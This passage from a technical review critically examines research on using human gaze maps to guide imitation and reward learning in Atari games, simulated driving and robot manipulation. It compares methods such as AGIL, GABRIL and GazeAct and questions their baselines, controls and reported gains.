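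The researchers acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a useful policy needs features that contain more information than the gaze map. They also point out that robustness isn't enough, since a policy that always takes the same action is robust too. The φ they actually use can't be inverted, because averaging across the stack discards which features were active, and the softmax discards their overall strength.

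When φ discards information, the network can use misleading information without increasing the loss. The features at the traffic light's position may depend on a large part of the image, including the brake lamp. The network could use one feature there when the lamp is on and another when it is off, without changing the average. Its activation map would then match the driver's gaze perfectly even though its action depended on the lamp.

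The proposition is therefore useful mainly for describing what a complete guarantee would require. It doesn't show how much robustness remains when the conditions hold only approximately, so it can't show that a closer match to human gaze makes a policy safer. It also doesn't extend the method to mistakes that a gaze map can't represent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL isn't designed for causal confusion over time, such as when a policy repeats its previous action because demonstrators usually repeated theirs.

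## Results from imitation learning in games and driving

Much of the evidence on gaze supervision comes from Atari games, because the score measures how well a policy plays and a trained policy can easily play hundreds of games. AGIL, an early success from 2018, has a second pathway that receives the gaze-masked picture, and it learned Atari games better than ordinary behavioural cloning. Saran and colleagues later tested whether that gain came from the gaze or just from the second pathway.

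### AGIL with the gaze taken out

For this control, they retrained AGIL on 20 games but gave both pathways the unmasked picture. The resulting network is as large as AGIL's but receives no gaze. They compared both versions, and their own coverage loss, with ordinary cloning:

gain = (score − cloning score) / cloning score

The table gives the mean gain over the 20 games. The medians, calculated from each game's scores, show the result in a typical game.

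| Method | 15 minutes of play: mean | 15 minutes: median | 300 minutes of play: mean | 300 minutes: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pathway, no gaze | 1.0% | 0% | 28.4% | 14% |
| AGIL | 10.1% | 8% | 52.3% | 9% |
| Coverage loss | 95.1% | 47% | 86.2% | 57% |

With 300 minutes of demonstrations, adding the second pathway without gaze produced more than half of AGIL's mean gain. AGIL beat this gaze-free version in only 9 of the 20 games, and its median gain was lower. Its mean gain was higher because of a few large improvements, such as in Venture and Seaquest. AGIL's results are therefore weak evidence that the gaze itself helped.

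### The coverage loss on 20 games

The coverage loss, which needs no extra pathway, did much better. It beat cloning in 19 of 20 games with 15 minutes of data and in all 20 with 300 minutes.

The 95.1% average gain is misleading. In Montezuma's Revenge the score rose from 100 to 1,200, a gain of 1,100%, and without that game the average is 42%. One large gain can inflate an average of percentage changes because a score can't fall by more than 100% but can rise without limit.

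Tuning may also have inflated the method's results. Saran and colleagues tried seven weights for the gaze loss, while plain cloning has no such weight to adjust. If the gaze loss had no effect and they kept the best of seven equally noisy results for each game, the method would still beat a single cloning run about seven times out of eight, or in 17 or 18 games out of 20. This matters only if they chose the weight by game score, and it is less likely to explain a typical gain of 47%. But their margins of error cover only variation across 30 plays of a trained policy, not variation between training runs.

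Another reason for caution is that cloning scored lower with 300 minutes of data than with 15 in eight of the 20 games. In Alien, the score fell from 1,575 to 694. Training may have varied from run to run, or the drops may have occurred because the larger dataset mixes several players, who may act differently in the same situation. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* avoids mixing players by using only one player's recordings for each of its three Atari games.

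### Gaze compared with movement on the screen

Players often look at things that move, so a gaze map might help just by marking movement. To test this, Saran and colleagues replaced the gaze maps with maps of what had changed between frames. They used a variant of behavioral cloning that infers the player's actions from the frames, so the results don't transfer directly to ordinary behavioral cloning.

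With 15 minutes of data, motion maps raised scores by an average of 134.3%, compared with 160.9% for gaze. With 300 minutes, motion maps raised them by 212.9% and gaze by 343.6%. The gap at 300 minutes comes from a single game, Centipede, in which gaze raised the score by 4,460% and motion maps by 1,894%. Over the other 16 games for which both gains can be calculated, the averages are almost identical, at about 108%.

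The two kinds of map also produced the same score in half of the 20 games. In Name This Game, both policies scored 2,770 in all 30 plays, which suggests that they were repeating a fixed routine whatever was on the screen. With 15 minutes of data, gaze keeps a modest lead even without Centipede (131% to 112%). The control therefore suggests that gaze may add something to motion, but that its advantage is less clear than it appears from the averages.

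### GABRIL on normal and misleading screens

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL more thoroughly. They recorded 1,160 minutes of play across 15 games, trained eight models for each method and game, and had each model play 100 times. They did this twice, once with normal screens and once with the player's previous action shown on them, the misleading cue that de Haan and colleagues introduced.

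The next table shows mean gains over cloning. OREO is a gaze-free method that sorts similar-looking parts of the picture into groups that roughly correspond to objects. It hides whole groups at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them.

| Method | Uses gaze | Normal screens | Previous action displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage loss | Yes | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
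| Predicting gaze as a second output | Yes | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with OREO | Yes | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | Yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, 179%, but this compares GABRIL's gain over cloning with other methods' gains, so it does not mean that scores nearly tripled.

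On normal screens, GABRIL did no better on average than OREO, which doesn't use gaze, so a developer could have had the same benefit without an eye tracker. GABRIL did better when the screen contained a misleading cue, in this case a displayed action. OREO hides the displayed action some of the time, but it is just as likely to hide enemies because it can't distinguish which matters. GABRIL's gaze maps mark the enemies and mostly leave out the displayed action, and its loss reduces the network's response to unmarked areas. These results are consistent with gaze helping most when the misleading cue lies outside the area people look at.

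The scores support this reading. Averaged over the 15 games, displaying the previous action lowered cloning's score by about 30%, OREO's by 31% and GABRIL's by 22%, so gaze prevented roughly a quarter of the loss. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL still scored lower with the misleading display than plain cloning did without it.

The display was also an easy cue for gaze to exclude. Banayeeanzade and colleagues added it to the training images, apparently after recording, so the players could not have looked at it. A brake lamp that lights up in front of a driver is a harder test because the driver might look at it. And if the display always appears in the same place, a policy could learn to ignore it from a single average gaze map, or a developer could cover that part of the screen. GABRIL's results include no test with shuffled or average maps, so they don't show that the player's gaze at each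 moment mattered.

Adding gaze to OREO by combining it with GABRIL worked better than OREO alone on both kinds of screen. In Demon Attack and Seaquest, GABRIL still performed reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze recordings. These were the two games in which GABRIL helped most on normal screens, so other games might benefit less from so little gaze.

### Why did the coverage loss stop working?

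Saran and colleagues found that the coverage loss nearly doubled cloning's scores on average, but in GABRIL's tests it added almost nothing. In both papers, the authors' own method outperformed the other gaze methods they tested.

Part of the conflict comes from averaging and from the choice of games. The studies share 11 games, which don't include Montezuma's Revenge. On those games, the coverage loss improved performance by an average of 45% in Saran and colleagues' tests with 15 minutes of data, and by 2% in GABRIL's. Comparing only the shared games removes about half of the original gap, but the remaining gap is still large.

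The earlier cloning policies may also have been so weak that almost any help would have improved them. They saw one frame at a time, so they couldn't tell which way a ball was moving. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned the number of frames for each method. Their plain cloning outscored Saran and colleagues' 15-minute cloning in nine of the 11 shared games, and the version with the coverage loss in eight. The comparison is loose because the game settings differed. Weak baselines also can't be the whole explanation, because the coverage loss helped even more on these games (a 70% gain) with 300 minutes of data, when several of the cloning policies were much stronger.

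The two papers also used different gaze data. Saran and colleagues used Atari-HEAD, in which the game pauses at each frame until the player acts. They trained on maps from a gaze predictor so that every method they compared would use the same kind of map. A predictor may smooth out stray glances, which would make its maps cleaner than the recordings. In GABRIL, people played without these pauses, and the maps came from their recorded gaze. Neither paper compares recorded with predicted gaze on the same demonstrations.

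The width of the maps may matter more. Saran and colleagues spread each gaze point over one degree, which is about 2 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically on an 84-by-84 frame. GABRIL's Gaussian has a width of 15. For a single gaze point in the middle of the screen and a network that spreads its attention evenly, the coverage loss is about 4.3 with the narrow map and 0.6 with the wide one. If Banayeeanzade and colleagues used GABRIL's wide maps for the coverage loss, a network that had learned nothing from gaze would already have had a low loss.

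The demonstrations may also differ in quality, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues suspected when cloning did badly on Atari-HEAD. For their own data, they discarded episodes where the player was distracted or played badly, and kept only play that beat the best reinforcement-learning policies. Better demonstrations could leave less for gaze to correct. But the filtering should also have made the gaze data cleaner, which should have helped the coverage loss.

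The evidence supports averaging as a partial cause, and weak baselines are a likely one too. It can't separate the effects of map width, tuning and recording quality, because neither team ran both losses on both datasets. GABRIL's figures are the better guide to what a developer should expect, since they come from eight trained models per game. However, the gap between the studies shows that the benefit of a gaze loss can depend heavily on its setup.

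The tests with the previous action displayed agree somewhat more closely. In Saran and colleagues' version, the display lowered scores by an average of 47.8% for cloning and 34.0% for the coverage loss, so gaze again prevented a little over a quarter of the damage. They also report a 571% advantage for the coverage loss over cloning on these screens. Most of that comes from the game H.E.R.O., in which cloning scored only 110 points and the coverage loss scored 10,038. The median advantage was 49%, about the same as on normal screens.

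### Driving in a simulated city

Driving is a harder test than a label at a fixed place, because a misleading cue in traffic can appear almost anywhere in the image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, and chose ten tasks that seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion. They recorded 20 successful drives of each task, 71 minutes in all. The driving score combines how much of the route the policy completes with penalties for collisions and other violations.

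GABRIL improved on behavior cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on unseen routes with different weather and lighting. No other method in the comparison gained as much. But each driving result comes from a single model, compared with eight for each Atari game, so some of the difference may be luck.

One example on Banayeeanzade and colleagues' project page shows a car about to turn left. The cloning policy's activations are strongest around the traffic lights for the side road, while GABRIL's are strongest around the oncoming cars and the light ahead. Because GABRIL trains these activations to resemble human gaze, the example doesn't show that the policy would give way to the oncoming cars.

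Gong and colleagues used the same drives to test AutoFocus-IL, their method that doesn't use human gaze. A vision-language model takes each scene and the driver's action as input and identifies the objects that matter for that action.

| Maps used in training | Training routes | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| None (cloning) | 47.8 | 12.2 |
| Objects in the current frame only | 49.8 | 16.0 |
| Objects in the current and past frames | 62.4 | 30.2 |

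The full method scored 2.2 points higher than the best gaze method on the training routes and 1.7 points higher on new ones. Its standard errors were 3.9 and 2.8 points, so these differences are too small to show that it is better. Similar performance still counts against using gaze, because the maps needed no eye tracker and no extra work from the driver.

Most of the improvement came from adding past frames. They may help by filling in objects that the software briefly missed, or by making the maps cover more of the picture and change less abruptly. If the second reason is important, the shape and timing of a map can matter as much as whether it marks the right objects. GABRIL's gaze maps also combine several frames, so some of its gain could have the same source.

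The same team also added icons for the driver's previous braking, steering and throttle to the top of each picture. Scores fell, but AutoFocus-IL remained the best method on both sets of routes. Predicting gaze as a second output scored nearly as well as AutoFocus-IL on the training routes but much worse on new ones.

### Gaze from drivers in virtual reality

Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, tried to correct an existing policy, Learning by Cheating, which sometimes ran red lights or failed to move off when the light changed. In one scene, blurring the base of the traffic light affected the policy's output most, although the lamps are at the top.

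Seven people drove in the CARLA simulator wearing a virtual reality headset that tracked their eyes, which gave about 70 minutes of usable data. They could turn their heads to look around, as in a real car. The simulator recorded each gaze point as a position in the virtual street, so the point stayed in place as the car moved.

The training method uses three versions of each picture: the original, one blurred where the driver looked in the previous 15 seconds, and one blurred everywhere else. The loss penalises the policy unless blurring the gazed-at places changes its internal features more than blurring the rest does. Unlike GABRIL, which only encourages stronger activations where the human looked, this method trains on how removing information changes the features.

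Biswas and colleagues tested the policies on 36 long routes and scored each policy out of 100. Overlap measures how closely the places that affect a policy's output match where people looked, from 0 (no match) to 1.

| Further training | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human and automatic drives, no gaze loss | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and automatic drives, with gaze loss | 9.61 | 0.18 |
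| Automatic drives with rule-made gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |
| Human drives only, with gaze loss | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human drives only, gaze loss alone | 0.42 | 0.22 |

More training without gaze, the control in the second row, raised the score by 0.80 points, and adding the gaze loss raised it by another 1.80. These are small changes to a policy that still drives badly, and Biswas and colleagues give no margins of error. They also didn't test the same loss with gaze from other moments, so the benefit could come partly from training on blurred pictures.

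The policy with the most human-like attention drove the worst by far. It had trained on gaze alone, and seems to have lost much of what it had learned about driving. This shows in practice that a policy can match gaze closely and still lack what it needs to choose an action, which is a problem with GABRIL's proposition.

The best driving model learned from gaze points generated by a simple program instead of human gaze. The program checked which objects were in the scene and usually chose the most important from a fixed list that put the car in front first and pedestrians second. Biswas and colleagues suggest that this worked better because real gaze is noisier. However, the model also trained on different drives, produced by an automatic driver, and the table has no result for training on those drives without the gaze loss. The program also needed the exact position and type of every object,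 which are available in a simulator but not on a real street.

When Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried this three-picture method themselves, it did slightly worse than the coverage loss on Atari, with gains of 1.3% on normal screens and 0.6% on misleading ones. In CARLA, it ranked second to GABRIL, so a gaze method's ranking in games evidently doesn't reliably predict its ranking in driving.

### Driving results from 2026

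In *FocusDrive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts drivers' gaze better than earlier models on most measures. But they used human annotations instead of gaze to train a system to plan a car's path. For selected scenes, a person marked the position of the object that best explained the driving decision. The researchers reasoned that planning needs marks that connect an object to a decision, and that gaze doesn't provide this connection.

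An object was marked in 13.1% of the training scenes, and the planner learned to name the object and point to its place in the image before writing its plan. On a benchmark based on recorded traffic, it scored 88.9 out of 100, compared with 87.6 for a planner that reasoned only in text. After further training by reinforcement learning, the scores were 91.1 and 90.2. The marks may not account for all of the improvement, because the two planners also differed in how they wrote out their reasoning, and there was no test with marks in the wrong places. The result supports telling a driving system what to attend to, but it isn't evidence for using human gaze to do it.

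Cheap eye trackers have so far given disappointing results. In *Can Webcam Gaze Constrain Mesa-Objectives in Driving Models?*, Anderson, Boutar and colleagues (2026) asked whether gaze could stop a model from learning an unintended goal, such as flagging everything that moves instead of real hazards. Forty people watched dashcam clips and pressed a key when they saw a hazard, while a webcam estimated where they were looking.

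Adding gaze to the model's inputs made no significant difference in any of three experiments. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average improvements were 0.001, 0.002 and 0.008. Calibrating with 440 clicks instead of 45 didn't help. The typical webcam error was 196 pixels and the median hazard was 36 pixels wide, so the recordings could rarely show which object a person was looking at.

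The study also shows that a single training run can mislead. In one early run, gaze improved performance by 7.4%, but the improvement disappeared when Anderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data. The CARLA comparison of GABRIL with behavior cloning also used only one trained model per method.

Anderson and colleagues' negative result applies only loosely to gaze supervision, because their model received gaze as an input and had no gaze loss directing its attention. Poor tracking is a plausible but unproven explanation for the failure. They plan to test it by giving the model perfect gaze labels, which would show whether the model can benefit from gaze at all.

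## Results from imitation learning in robot manipulation

Robot manipulation should suit gaze supervision better than driving does, because the operator usually deals with one object at a time. The main doubt is whether the gains come from where the operator looked or from something else about the training.

### Early robots that cropped the picture

A group at the University of Tokyo did much of the early work. Its 2020 study made a robot more robust by having it disregard irrelevant objects, according to *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck* (2025). Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi then taught a robot to thread a needle (*Gaze-based dual resolution deep imitation learning for high-precision dexterous robot manipulation*, 2021). The operator wore a headset that displayed the robot's camera picture and tracked their eyes. A network learned to predict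 the gaze point from a small copy of the picture. The robot used that copy for fast movements and a sharp crop around the predicted gaze point for slow, precise ones.

This robot threaded the needle in 13 of 16 trials. With only the small copy of the picture it succeeded twice, and with the whole picture at full resolution it never succeeded. But neither comparison isolates the effect of gaze. The small copy was a tenth of the original width, probably too coarse to show the eye of a needle. The full-resolution policy couldn't pick up the thread, so it had learned very little. A crop centred on the needle by object-detection software might have worked just as well.

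The group later collected 224,210 short demonstrations with gaze, about 150 hours in all. Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Multi-task real-robot data with gaze attention for dual-arm fine manipulation*, found that removing the gaze crop lowered success across 26 tasks, though removing it again replaced a sharp image with a coarse one. Their robot failed to fold T-shirts. A shirt reached the edges of the camera's view, where the eye tracker made large errors, and the gaze predictor trained on those recordings predicted the wrong locations.

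Chuang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of gaze from that of resolution. They compared their gaze-centred picture of 20 patches with two evenly divided pictures, one of 324 small patches and one of 20 large ones. Averaged over six simulated tasks, policies trained from scratch succeeded in about 68% of trials with the gaze-centred picture, 46% with the 324 small patches and 52% with the 20 large ones. Using fewer patches therefore helped a little by itself, and sharp vision near the predicted gaze point helped more.

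The advantage shrank when the image-processing network had already been trained on other pictures, with the gaze-centred version averaging about 74% and the 324-patch version 70%. On a real robot, the two performed about equally across two tasks (40% and 44%), and also with distracting objects added (35% and 33%). Gaze may have been making up for a weak vision system, in which case better vision systems would need it less. Chuang and colleagues didn't test a sharp area away from the predicted gaze point, so it is uncertain how much human gaze itself helped.

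### GazeAct

Pani and colleagues leave the image intact and use gaze only during training. For their dataset GazeAct, 20 people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, giving 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each. The tasks came from homes, kitchens, hospitals, laboratories and sport. Operators steered two robot arms while watching the robot's camera image on a monitor with an eye tracker, so each gaze point was already a position in an image the policy would receive.

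The researchers trained π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, with and without a gaze loss on the same demonstrations. They tested both versions on a real robot, with 100 trials for each of 18 tasks. Half the trials used the familiar scene. In the other half, the researchers moved objects, changed the appearance of nearby things or added distractors.

| Trials | Without gaze loss | With gaze loss | Gain in points |
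|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 55.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 |
| Changed scenes | 40.3% | 50.3% | 10.0 |
| All | 48.1% | 58.6% | 10.5 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the overall rates are 45.8–50.4% and 56.3–60.8%, so chance variation between trials can't explain the gain. These intervals don't cover variation between training runs, which misled Anderson and colleagues in their webcam study. But a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation, because the gaze loss improved results on all 18 tasks and a similar gain appeared in a different model, OpenVLA, whose average on six tasks rose from 45.2% to 55.7%.

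It is harder to say which tasks benefit most. Pani and colleagues think gaze helps particularly when a robot has to find a small object, a point of contact or a target area. Some results fit this, such as gains of 15 points for putting a syringe on a tray and 13 for putting a pill in a pill case. But turning on a tap gained only 6 points, although the robot has to find the handle. The largest gain, 25 points, came from putting a cup on a plate.

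The gaze loss improved performance about as much in changed scenes as in familiar ones. Changing the scene lowered the ordinary policy's performance by 15.5 points and the gaze-trained policy's by 16.5. If the gaze loss worked mainly by preventing causal confusion, it should have helped more in changed scenes, where misleading features no longer accompany the right action. It seems to have made the robot better at the tasks in general, without making it less sensitive to change. This isn't decisive, because causal confusion can also cause failures in familiar scenes once a policy controls the robot. The changed scenes also mix several kinds of change, and gaze might help with distractors but not with moved objects.

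### Carrying gaze from one camera to another

Operators watched one camera view at a time, so the researchers had to calculate where each gaze point belonged in the other two. Because small errors in the measured distance or the wrist position shift the calculated point, they then corrected it by matching visual details.

To check this, an annotator marked the correct position in 300 pairs of pictures. The calculation alone was off by an average of 2.57 patches, and the correction reduced the error to 1.36. If each picture has 16 by 16 patches, as in the team's earlier work, that is about 8.5% of the picture's width. The peak of the gaze map will then often fall on a neighbouring patch. This hardly matters for a dinner plate, but for the button on a rice cooker it could mean marking the lid instead.

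The transfer failed for 20 to 30% of wrist-camera targets, and the policy trained on a map marking the centre of the image instead. Sometimes what the operator is looking at doesn't appear in the wrist camera's image, so no correct position exists. The central map may do little harm when the gripper is approaching something in the middle of that image, but it is wrong when the operator is looking at a plate across the table.

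These errors affect only the views the operator wasn't watching, and the gaze loss still improved the policy. Since GazeAct keeps the original recordings, researchers could redo the transfer with better software and see whether the gain grows.

### How much depends on whose gaze it is

On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues trained the same model with the same loss but different maps.

| Map used in training | Average success | Change from no gaze loss |
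|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | – |
| Uniform | 49.5% | −10.0 |
| Centre of the picture | 55.5% | −4.0 |
| Predicted by software | 67.2% | +7.7 |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% | +14.0 |

Recorded gaze gave the best result on every task. But the uniform and central maps are weak baselines, because both made the policy worse than training without a gaze loss. A uniform map penalises the model for concentrating on anything, including the cup it should pick up. The results with central maps show that the gain didn't come only from attending to the centre of the image, and they suggest that the fallback maps for the wrist cameras hurt performance.

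The predicted maps are a stronger alternative, recovering about 55% of the gain. Pani and colleagues say these maps came from a "saliency estimator", which usually means software that marks whatever stands out in a picture. But they cite the Global-Local Correlation network (GLC), which predicts where people look in first-person video. Its maps are synthetic gaze, so this comparison has no control free of human gaze.

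The comparison does measure the gain from recording the operators' own gaze instead of using a model of other people's gaze. That gain was 6.3 points on these tasks, with a margin of error of about 5 points from variation between trials. It could come from the operators' knowledge of the task, or simply from gaze maps that were sharper than the predicted ones. The study lacks a shuffled-gaze control, which would help separate these explanations.

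A good control would replace gaze maps with maps of the relevant objects. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani, 2025) trains vision-language models with the same kind of loss, but takes the target maps from boxes or points that mark the relevant object. *ReconVLA* (2025) trains a robot policy to reconstruct the part of the image containing the object it has to handle. It calls this part the "gaze region", although the region is based on the object rather than on human gaze. If marking the cup and then the plate worked as well as recorded gaze, developers would not need an eye tracker.

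### Training on synthetic gaze alone

Two members of the GazeAct team, Pani and Yang, had already tried the method without recording any operators. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, published in March 2026, they used GLC to add synthetic gaze to existing demonstrations. Their main test was LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark in which a robot picks up a bowl from one of ten places and puts it on a plate. The average success rate over three training runs rose from 85.9% to 95.5%.

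More than half of that gain came from one starting place.

| Where the bowl starts | Without gaze loss | With synthetic gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the plate | 50.0% | 100% |
| On the wooden cabinet | 70.3% | 100% |
| Between the plate and a ramekin | 83.3% | 100% |
| Next to the ramekin | 85.7% | 100% |
| Four other places | 90–100% | No change |
| On the cookie box | 100% | 91.3% |
| In the cabinet drawer | 80.0% | 73.3% |

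If the task with the bowl next to the plate is excluded, the average gain falls from 9.6 to 5.0 points. The ordinary policy did better than the gaze-trained one when the bowl was on the cookie box or in the drawer. Pani and Yang illustrate one failure in which the gaze-trained model attended to the cabinet handle instead of the bowl. They suggest that a better gaze predictor would help. But the handle may also be a reasonable place for a person to look, in which case better prediction wouldn't fix the error, because the gaze itself would be on the wrong object for the policy.

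Averaged over this and three other sets of LIBERO tasks, success rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. Synthetic gaze also helped on a real robot, for example raising success at putting a cube on a plate from 32% to 44%. That evidence is shakier, because the paper's discussion of its limitations says the method had not yet been tried on a physical robot.

The more informative comparison used DeepGaze, which also predicts human gaze, but from single pictures instead of video. With DeepGaze maps, success on LIBERO-Spatial was 86.3%, almost the same as with no gaze loss, and no starting place differed from the ordinary policy by more than 5 points. The same loss with GLC maps added 9.6 points. The gain therefore depends on what the maps mark. This is stronger evidence against a pure side effect of the training method than the drop to 57.1% with uniform maps.

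GLC's advantage may come from information about what the robot does next. GLC doesn't receive the instruction, but the clip it processes during training can include later frames. If the arm is about to reach for the bowl on the stove, those frames help show which bowl matters. GLC may thus partly be detecting the object that the robot will handle, and a program that marked that object directly might do as well.

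Adapting GLC to simulation with real human gaze did not improve the policies. For this, Pani and Yang recorded the gaze of people watching videos of the simulated tasks. Policies trained with the adapted GLC scored 94.8%, slightly below the 95.5% with the original. This doesn't contradict the GazeAct result, in which the operators' own gaze worked better than predictions, because people watching a video may look at different things than an operator does.

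GazeAct also includes a LIBERO-Spatial test, with gaze recorded from people watching the demonstrations. Training with gaze raised success from 57.9% to 69.6%, with gains for all ten starting places. The gaze-trained policy still scored 16 points below Pani and Yang's earlier policy without gaze. The two studies used different models and may have used different camera views, so their scores provide little evidence about whether recorded or synthetic gaze is better.

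High scores on LIBERO also don't require human gaze, whether from an eye tracker or a gaze predictor. In *AVA-VLA* (2025), the robot policy learns for itself which patches to emphasise, and it averages 98.0% on the benchmark. It starts from a different model, so the gap between 98.0% and 90.8% isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

### A narrow range of useful loss weights

Both studies tried three weights for the gaze loss, written λ.

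| Weight λ | GazeAct, recorded gaze, six tasks | LIBERO, synthetic gaze, four sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze loss) | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 41.6% |

In both cases, the gain appears only at a weight of 0.001. At 0.01 it disappears, and in GazeAct the average is slightly below the baseline, with four of the six tasks worse than before. At 10, gaze supervision seriously hurts performance. Neither study tested weights between 0.001 and 0.01, or below 0.001, so the best weight could be lower.

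Even a weight of 0.01 adds only about 0.04 to the total loss if the gaze map covers 4 of 256 patches evenly and the model spreads its attention over all of them. The effect of that addition depends on the size of the action loss, which varies between models and datasets, so a developer can't assume that a weight of 0.001 will suit another robot.

Pani and colleagues take the pattern to mean that gaze works best as a gentle hint. That seems right, but a developer then needs robot trials to find the weight, and choosing the weight by the results of those trials can exaggerate the benefit. Success rose by 14.0 percentage points on the six tasks used to compare weights and by 8.8 points, from 42.3% to 51.1%, on the other twelve. The team may have chosen the weight of 0.001 in the earlier study, before these trials. If not, 8.8 points is the safer estimate of what gaze added.

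The gain also depends on which layers the loss uses. When Pani and Yang applied it to the average of all layers instead of only the last, most of the gain disappeared, and success on LIBERO-Spatial was 87.0%.

### Why operators' gaze helped one robot and harmed another

GazeAct improved performance on every task using gaze from people operating a leader-follower robot. In a much smaller test, Ishida and colleagues found that gaze from people operating the same kind of robot made a policy perform far worse than it did without gaze. The two studies differ in how they used the gaze, how they obtained the maps and what the operators were watching. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so any explanation for the different results is an inference.

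The best-supported explanation is the difference in training method. Ishida and colleagues' fractal patterns could hide the fork whenever the operator was looking at the gripper. GazeAct's loss keeps every object visible and, at a weight of 0.001, shifts the model's attention only slightly.

Within a single study, a harsher method can turn a gain into a loss. In GazeAct, raising the weight to 10 changed a gain of 14.0 points into a loss of 21.5 with the same recordings. Pani and Yang also tried reducing the detail away from the predicted gaze point, and success on LIBERO-Spatial fell to 78.5%, 7.4 points below the policy without gaze.

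Removing parts of the image seems to do harm mainly when the gaze map points to the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues' needle-threading robot discarded everything outside a small crop for its precise movements, and it succeeded with gaze from a remote operator. Ishida and colleagues' own blending method also worked well with gaze from people using their bare hands.

Predicted gaze is a weaker explanation for the harm. Ishida and colleagues also used GLC, which may have performed badly on images from a camera it wasn't trained on. But GazeAct also applied an off-the-shelf GLC model to unfamiliar robot images, and the resulting maps still raised success by 7.7 points. Poor predictions could have contributed to the harm, especially when combined with blending, but using predicted gaze doesn't necessarily cause harm by itself.

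The operators' view may matter more. In GazeAct and in Kim and colleagues' work, operators watched images from the robot's camera, while Ishida and colleagues' leader-follower operators looked directly at an arm some distance away. GazeAct's operators could switch to a wrist camera for a close view of the grasp, where the gripper and the object are often side by side. In that view, a glance at the gripper might mark some of the same patches as a glance at the object, but from further away it could miss the object completely.

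However, people may still look at the gripper when they watch a camera picture, as Ishida and colleagues found with the robot's overhead view. They didn't train a policy on that gaze data, and Pani and colleagues don't report how often GazeAct's operators watched the gripper.

The most likely explanation is that Ishida and colleagues combined gaze that often pointed at the gripper with a method that hid whatever the gaze missed. GazeAct probably had better-placed gaze, and its weak loss could tolerate the remaining mistakes. Its model had also learned from much other robot data, which may have made it less sensitive to errors in the gaze.

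GazeAct's recordings would allow a direct test. Researchers could measure how often the operators looked at the gripper, then use the same recorded gaze to train one policy with the gaze loss and another with image blending. If only the blended policy did worse than a policy trained without gaze, image blending would be the main cause of the earlier failure. If both did better, the likelier cause would be where Ishida and colleagues' operators looked, or how badly the software predicted their gaze.

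## Results from reward learning

The systems in the game, driving and robot studies mostly learned to copy actions. Gaze might help more in reward learning, which infers the goal behind the actions, because demonstrations often fit more than one goal. Someone who puts a ladle down between a plate and a bowl may have wanted it beside the plate or beside the bowl. Repeating the demonstration with the same table layout doesn't show which, but the two goals require different placements once somebody moves the bowl. If the person kept looking at the bowl, that is a hint that they wanted the ladle beside it.

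### A ladle between a plate and a bowl

*Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019) tested this case. People wearing eye-tracking glasses were told to place a ladle either "to the left of the red plate" or "to the right of the yellow bowl", both of which described the same spot. They did it with their own hands in front of the robot's camera (a video demonstration) and by moving the robot's arm (hands-on teaching). Recordings from 16 people were usable. On average, people looked longer at the plate or bowl mentioned in their instruction. The difference was significant for videos, but in hands-on teaching it was significant only for people who had never operated a robot.

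The researchers built this into Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which rates every candidate reward R by how well it explains the demonstrations D and how plausible it was beforehand:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

P(D | R) is high when the demonstrated actions would earn more under R than the alternatives. It is the same for the plate reward and the bowl reward, so the demonstrations can't decide between them. Saran and colleagues replaced the prior P(R) with one that depends on gaze, G:

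P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) P(R | G), where P(R | G) = −Σ Iᵢⱼ fᵢ / fⱼ

Here fᵢ is the time the person spent looking at object i. Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the person looked at i longer than at j but the reward gives more weight to places around j, and 0 otherwise. If someone looks at the bowl for three seconds and the plate for one, a reward based on the plate gets a penalty of 3 and a reward based on the bowl gets none. The formula as printed is never above zero, so it isn't a probability, but it makes sense as a penalty on implausible rewards.

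To test the method, they learned rewards from five ambiguous demonstrations of each kind and tried those rewards on 100 simulated tables with the bowl and plate in different places. The loss is how far the robot's placement falls short of the best one under the real instruction.

| Demonstrations | Instruction | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five videos | Beside the bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 |
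| Five videos | Beside the plate | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Five hands-on | Beside the bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 |
| Five hands-on | Beside the plate | 0.081 | 0.032 |

Without gaze, the robot did well when the instruction was about the plate and badly when it was about the bowl, as if it had guessed "plate" every time. With a single hands-on demonstration, it did well on bowl instructions and badly on plate instructions.

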